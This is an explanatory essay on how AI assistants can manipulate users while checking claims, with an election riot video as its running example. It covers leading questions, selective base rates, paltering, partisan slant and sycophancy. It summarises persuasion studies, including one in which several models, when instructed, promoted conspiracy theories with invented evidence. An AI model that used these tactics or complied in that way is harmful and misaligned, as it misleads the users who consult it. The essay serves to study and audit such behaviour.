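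### How questions, base rates and verdicts can mislead

An assistant that asks "What ties this footage to Eastmere?" leaves the answer open, but "Why do you think someone released this a week before the election?" implies that there was a plan, and a user who tries to answer has partly accepted that. Even a neutral question can become pressure if the assistant repeats it. A user who is asked "Are you sure?" until she gives up learns to trust her own judgement less without learning anything about the video.

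An assistant can mislead a user by choosing which base rate to show. In the earlier riot video example, which used invented rates, the chance that the caption was false was 29% or 97%, depending on which past videos the assistant compared it with. Showing both figures informs the user, but an assistant that shows only the 97% to get her to drop the video is tricking her, even though the figure is accurate.

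A verdict can overstate the evidence. If the assistant has traced a video captioned as a riot to a football match, it can fairly say "The caption is false." But if it has found only that no local outlet reported a riot, the same sentence presents a fairly good reason as a conclusive one.

An assistant can't entirely avoid influencing people, because it has to mention some fact first and choose some comparison. That doesn't excuse choosing the fact or the comparison for its effect on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man on a crowded train who can't help bumping into other passengers, but still has no right to bump a rival for a job out of the door.

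### How far a conversation moves people

The risk matters because chatbots often change people's minds. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each described the theory and the evidence for it, then rated their belief from 0 to 100. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, responded to each person's evidence in a three-round conversation that took about eight minutes. A control group talked to it about an unrelated topic, such as whether cats are better than dogs.

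Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first study and by 12.3 points more in the second. In both, people who discussed their theory lost about a fifth of their initial belief. Two months later, the effect in the first study had not faded. The chatbot also seems to have been honest. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of its claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

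Costello, Pennycook and Rand see this result as a challenge to the idea that people hold such beliefs mainly because the beliefs satisfy a need. It counts against the view that evidence can't change these people's minds, but less against Kunda's version of motivated reasoning, in which people often accept unwelcome conclusions when the arguments are strong. The effect was smaller, at about 6 points, among people who said the theory was extremely important to how they saw the world. Motivated reasoning would predict that, but it could also have happened because these people knew more arguments for the theory.

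A follow-up, *Just the facts*, compared eight versions of the conversation with 1,297 participants to find out which part changed people's minds. The conversations still worked when the researchers told people that the AI was trying to persuade them, and when the AI gave them facts without otherwise trying to persuade them. The effect disappeared only when the AI tried to persuade people without counterevidence. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, with 955 participants, found that the conversations also worked when people thought they were talking to a human. So the facts seem to matter more than any special authority people grant to machines. For false beliefs of this kind, an assistant may only need to inform people. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) has since applied the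 method to theories about events still in progress.

Factual claims also persuade people on political questions, where the claims are less reliable. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models try to change the opinions of 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. A conversation with GPT-4o changed people's opinions 41% more than a 200-word message it had written. Between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later.

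Models that researchers told to focus on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Models told to appeal to people's moral values did worse than those told only to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average.

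Many of those extra claims were wrong. About 81% of all the claims were accurate, but for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o the share fell from 78% to 62% when the researchers told it to concentrate on information. A model that has to produce 25 facts in a few minutes probably runs out of accurate ones. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a chatbot built for maximum persuasion would move opinions by 15.9 points and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. The errors themselves don't seem to persuade people. David Rand, who worked on the study, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

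Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested chatbots during the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned people to talk to an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates. They report larger effects on which candidate people preferred than researchers usually find for video adverts. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), and few voters would choose to sit through such a conversation. But someone who asks an assistant about the riot video has already chosen to talk to an AI, and doesn't expect it to campaign for a candidate.

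Chatbots may now also be better at persuasion than professionals. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than human experts in written conversations.

### The same methods work for falsehoods

Chatbots would be better at correcting false beliefs than at spreading them if people could tell good evidence from bad during a conversation. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction with 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot then argued either for or against it. More than nine in ten of the theories were false.

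In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards lowered belief in the theory by 12.1 points when it argued against it and raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for it. The ordinary version had almost the same effects. People also rated the chatbot that misled them as more informative and more collaborative than the one that corrected them, perhaps because it agreed with something they already partly believed.

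Three other results were more encouraging. The chatbot caused very large changes of mind more often when it argued against a theory than when it argued for one. People who had been misled and then saw a correction ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. Misleading conversations barely increased people's willingness to post in support of the theory, while corrective ones greatly reduced it.

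A simple instruction to use only accurate arguments also helped. With it, arguing for a theory raised belief by only 4.6 points, while arguing against one still lowered it by 11.0. The first effect was smaller partly because the chatbot sometimes refused to argue for the theory. But even when it complied and made mostly accurate claims, it raised belief by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context. Philosophers and psychologists call this paltering, and a fact-checker who went through such an argument line by line might find nothing to correct.

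An explanation can make an AI's wrong verdict more misleading. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) had 589 people rate headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), then rate them again after seeing an AI's verdict. Some saw only "true" or "false", and others also saw a reason. Wrong verdicts that came with a reason raised belief in false headlines by 0.32 points more than wrong verdicts alone, and lowered belief in true headlines by 0.72 points more.

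Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. That doesn't necessarily make them better arguments, because people were already right about many headlines, which often left honest explanations little room to change their ratings. The researchers had also picked out the best explanations from an old model, GPT-3. A bigger problem for the inattention account is that people who scored high on the Cognitive Reflection Test had no clear protection. Reflection helps people notice that a headline is implausible, and a good explanation may remove that clue. Participants did put less trust in an explanation for a false headline when its conclusion didn't follow from its premises, which people can check without knowing any facts.

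### When the fact-checker takes a side

In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) tested two openly slanted fact-checking chatbots, both running on GPT-5.1, with 705 Americans. One searched only left-leaning outlets and was instructed to reflect left-leaning principles, and the other did the same with right-leaning outlets and principles. Participants rated their trust in each political headline on a five-point scale, questioned a chatbot about it, and then rated the headline again.

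| Chatbot's verdict | Change in trust, first study | Change in trust, second study |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, correctly called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True headline, wrongly called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, correctly called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False headline, wrongly called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

A wrong verdict lowered trust in a true headline about as much as a correct one raised it. The chatbots' politics made surprisingly little difference. They mattered mainly for true headlines far from the participant's views, where a chatbot whose politics opposed the participant's raised trust less.

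That suggests people will accept a correction from the other side, which is reassuring, but it also means they mostly weren't wary of political slant. In the second study, where participants chose a chatbot, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning one and 64% of conservatives the right-leaning one, so people may get most of their errors from their own side. Both chatbots also had to cite a professional fact-checking site when they could, and they were right about 80% to 91% of the headlines. The experiment therefore tested slanted presentation of mostly accurate verdicts, but a company that wanted slanted verdicts could drop the requirement to cite fact-checkers.

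People sometimes resist a chatbot they think is partisan. Grok's name had that effect in Renault and colleagues' experiment, and *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports a similar effect in conversations where ChatGPT tried to correct misconceptions about economics. But if suspicion of bias is people's main defence, it protects them only when they can see the bias.

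A conversational tone can also make an AI's answers more believable. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes an experiment at Penn State in which 477 people asked an AI health assistant a question and got a wrong answer, for example that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy. They found the answer more credible when the assistant was more conversational, although its tone was no evidence that the answer was true. Because every answer was wrong, the experiment can't show whether a conversational tone makes people more likely to believe false answers in particular or answers in general.

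### Slant without a false statement

An assistant can favour one candidate while saying only true things. Suppose each Eastmere campaign posts ten false claims, and the assistant corrects eight of Marsh's and two of Dale's. When someone asks about the others, perhaps it says it "can't comment on political matters". All ten corrections are right, but readers will probably conclude that Marsh's side lies four times as often. Some may also assume that Dale's eight uncorrected claims are true.

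The choice of sources can have the same effect. An assistant that relies on a newspaper friendly to Dale will find plenty of accurate reports about Marsh's mistakes and fewer about Dale's, even if nobody planned it. Lin and colleagues instructed their chatbots to be truthful, but Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai's commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* warns that AI persuasion can still spread "uneven inaccuracies" because models have more information about some things than others (quoted in Nature Asia).

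An assistant can also slant its answers by agreeing with whoever is asking. Danry and colleagues mention that training on human feedback can encourage sycophancy, in which a model matches users' beliefs at the expense of the truth. Suppose a Marsh supporter writes, "Look what Dale's thugs did last night, is this real?" The assistant answers, correctly, that the footage looks authentic and that tensions have been high. A Dale supporter writes, "They're passing this rubbish off as Eastmere, aren't they?" and is told that old footage often circulates with false captions. Neither answer contains a false statement, and the assistant hasn't favoured a candidate, but it has left both users more confident in what they already thought, even though only one of them was right.

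### A test for help

Researchers can use signal detection theory to tell these effects apart. They could show participants true and false posts that favour each side, let a random half use the assistant, and compare the two groups' discernment (d′) and acceptance thresholds (c).

Good help raises d′, people's ability to tell real media from fake. Help that moves only c, their threshold for believing a post, makes them more trusting or more suspicious. Help that moves c for only one side's posts is partisan persuasion, even if every sentence the assistant wrote was accurate.

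The table applies this to the Marsh supporter from the earlier example, showing the share of posts she would accept after three kinds of help.

| Kind of help | True Marsh posts | False Marsh posts | True Dale posts | False Dale posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 40% | 60% | 20% |
| Better discernment (d′ rises from 1.10 to 2.00) | 90% | 24% | 76% | 10% |
| General suspicion (c rises by 0.4 for all posts) | 67% | 26% | 44% | 11% |
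| Slant towards Marsh (c falls by 0.4 for Marsh posts) | 89% | 56% | 60% | 20% |

The slant would look like good judgement in a study that used only true posts favouring Marsh, as would general suspicion if all the posts were false. Most experiments on conspiracy theories have the second weakness, since nearly all the theories were false. In the 2024 study, about 1% of participants happened to name a real conspiracy, such as the CIA's MK Ultra experiments. Their belief did not fall measurably, and the difference from the change in belief in false theories was significant. This suggests better discernment, but the evidence comes from only a couple of dozen people.

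Lowering c, the threshold for judging a post true, may help a reader who sees mostly true posts make fewer mistakes. An assistant that lowers it should be able to say which base rate justifies the change.

Researchers also have to look at each candidate's supporters separately. If an assistant makes a Marsh supporter less strict about Dale's posts, it might be promoting Dale or reducing the supporter's partisan bias. To tell which, researchers need to check how it affects Dale's supporters.

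| What the assistant does | Marsh supporters' threshold for Marsh posts | Marsh supporters' threshold for Dale posts | Dale supporters' threshold for Marsh posts | Dale supporters' threshold for Dale posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours Marsh | Falls | Rises | Falls | Rises |
| Agrees with whoever is asking | Falls | Rises | Rises | Falls |
| Reduces partisan bias | Rises | Falls | Falls | Rises |

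If the researchers averaged over all users, the sycophantic assistant would look neutral, because its effects on the two groups would cancel out. Uneven accuracy needs a separate check. An assistant that is right about Marsh's posts more often than about Dale's will raise d′ more for one side than the other, and its users will be left believing more of one side's fakes.

The test works only for claims that are true or false. Many of the issues in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were about what the government should do, and d′ can't be calculated for those. An assistant can correct a person's false beliefs about how much money a tax would raise, but if it then pushes her towards supporting the tax, no score will show that this helped her.

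The test also doesn't measure how the assistant persuades people, so an assistant that bullied or lied to them until they rejected every fake would get an excellent d′.

### Is it harmless to move people towards the truth?

There was no riot in Eastmere, and if an assistant convinces someone of that by showing her evidence, there is little to worry about. In *Just the facts*, the AI still persuaded people after they were told it wanted to change their minds. Influence that depends on evidence and still works when the person knows about it is close to what philosophers mean by rational persuasion.

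The reply is weaker when the assistant uses other means. Suppose it falsely tells the Marsh supporter that Marsh has disowned the video. She now rightly believes the riot didn't happen, but her reason for thinking so will disappear when she hears Marsh mention the video in a speech. She may then believe in the riot more firmly than before, and she will have good grounds for ignoring the assistant next time. Massimo Renzo's account of manipulation is about action, but it would cover a similar case. He thinks we can manipulate people into doing what they have reason to do by getting them to do it for the wrong reason.

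Many philosophers would object to manipulation even if it caused no harm later. In one example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. Most people would probably forgive the friend, but helping her honestly still seems better. One explanation is that manipulation interferes with a person's control over her own decisions. Another is that it treats her as a device to operate instead of someone to reason with.

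Some philosophers deny that manipulation is always wrong. Sarah Buss argues that it usually leaves people able to choose for themselves, and that much of it is benign, for example in courtship. Sophie Gibert thinks that manipulation is wrong only when it violates some other right. These arguments make it harder to say that a little harmless flattery wrongs anyone. They are a weaker defense of manipulation by an assistant that someone has consulted to find out what is true, because that person has asked for reasons and would object to getting something else.

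The strongest practical argument for limiting an assistant to accurate evidence is that the assistant will then do less damage when it is mistaken. That argument holds however the questions above are settled. An assistant usually can't detect its own mistakes, so it will defend them with the same methods it uses for correct answers. Warmth and confidence work equally well for both, but evidence is less effective at promoting mistakes. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told the chatbot to argue accurately, it lost about two-thirds of its power to promote conspiracy theories and very little of its power to correct them.

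That may not be enough in some emergencies. If a crowd were gathering to take revenge for the riot, most people would forgive an assistant for exaggerating its certainty. But showing the crowd the original football footage would usually work better, because they would have more reason to believe it than a chatbot's word.

### What developers promise, and how to check

OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules on how their assistants may influence users. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) organises its guidance for models around five values, including honesty and transparency, human agency, and faithfulness to what people intend. An earlier version, from February 2025, was more specific about slant and told models not to steer users in pursuit of an agenda, including through selective emphasis or by omitting viewpoints. Anthropic's constitution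 for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells Claude to change people's beliefs only by legitimate means such as evidence and sound argument. It also asks Claude to offer balanced perspectives where relevant and to respect people's right to reach their own conclusions.

These rules describe what the companies want, but models don't always follow them. In their last experiment, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told four leading models to argue for conspiracy theories and allowed them to invent evidence.

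| Model | Conversations in which it argued for the theory | Share of its claims that were false | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 21% | 4% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories it was instructed to promote, which shows that a company can build a capable model that resists such instructions. Claude made fewer false claims than Grok or Gemini, yet it raised belief in the theories at least as much as they did. All four companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

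Anyone can test an assistant for political slant by swapping the parties. A tester would send it the riot video with a caption blaming Dale's supporters, then again with one blaming Marsh's, and compare the answers. The verdict, confidence, kind of source and willingness to answer should all be the same. Because chatbots can give different answers to the same question, the tester would have to repeat the comparison many times. To check for sycophancy, the tester could keep the caption fixed and change only the politics of the person asking.

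The swap works best with invented or closely matched cases, since real evidence is rarely symmetrical. If Marsh's campaign posted more false claims than Dale's, an honest assistant would correct Marsh more often, but it should hold both campaigns to the same standard of proof.

Showing the evidence lets users check an answer, but many won't. In the Penn State experiment, a small warning icon did not lower trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button to verify the answer, and nearly half of those who had the option did so. Links also don't show what an assistant has left out. Users can't look for facts they don't know exist, so it would help if the assistant stated the best evidence against its own conclusion.

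Stating uncertainty can also mislead. In studies by He and colleagues, chatbots sometimes answered "unverifiable". This answer lowered trust in true headlines by 0.63 points in the first study but raised it slightly in the second, so the effect isn't settled. Still, some people seem to hear "I couldn't verify this" as "this is probably false". An assistant could add that its answer is no reason to think the post is false.

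A single user can't detect some kinds of slant, because she can't see which posts the assistant declined to check or what answer her neighbour got about the same video. Outside auditors could detect them if companies gave them a random sample of real requests and answers with the users' names removed. The auditors could have fact-checkers from across the political spectrum judge the answers, and run the d′ and c test on volunteers from both sides. They would need to test the finished product as well as the underlying model, because any business that builds on a model could change its slant. He and colleagues turned one model into a left-leaning fact-checker and a right-leaning one by changing its instructions and giving it a list of permitted websites.
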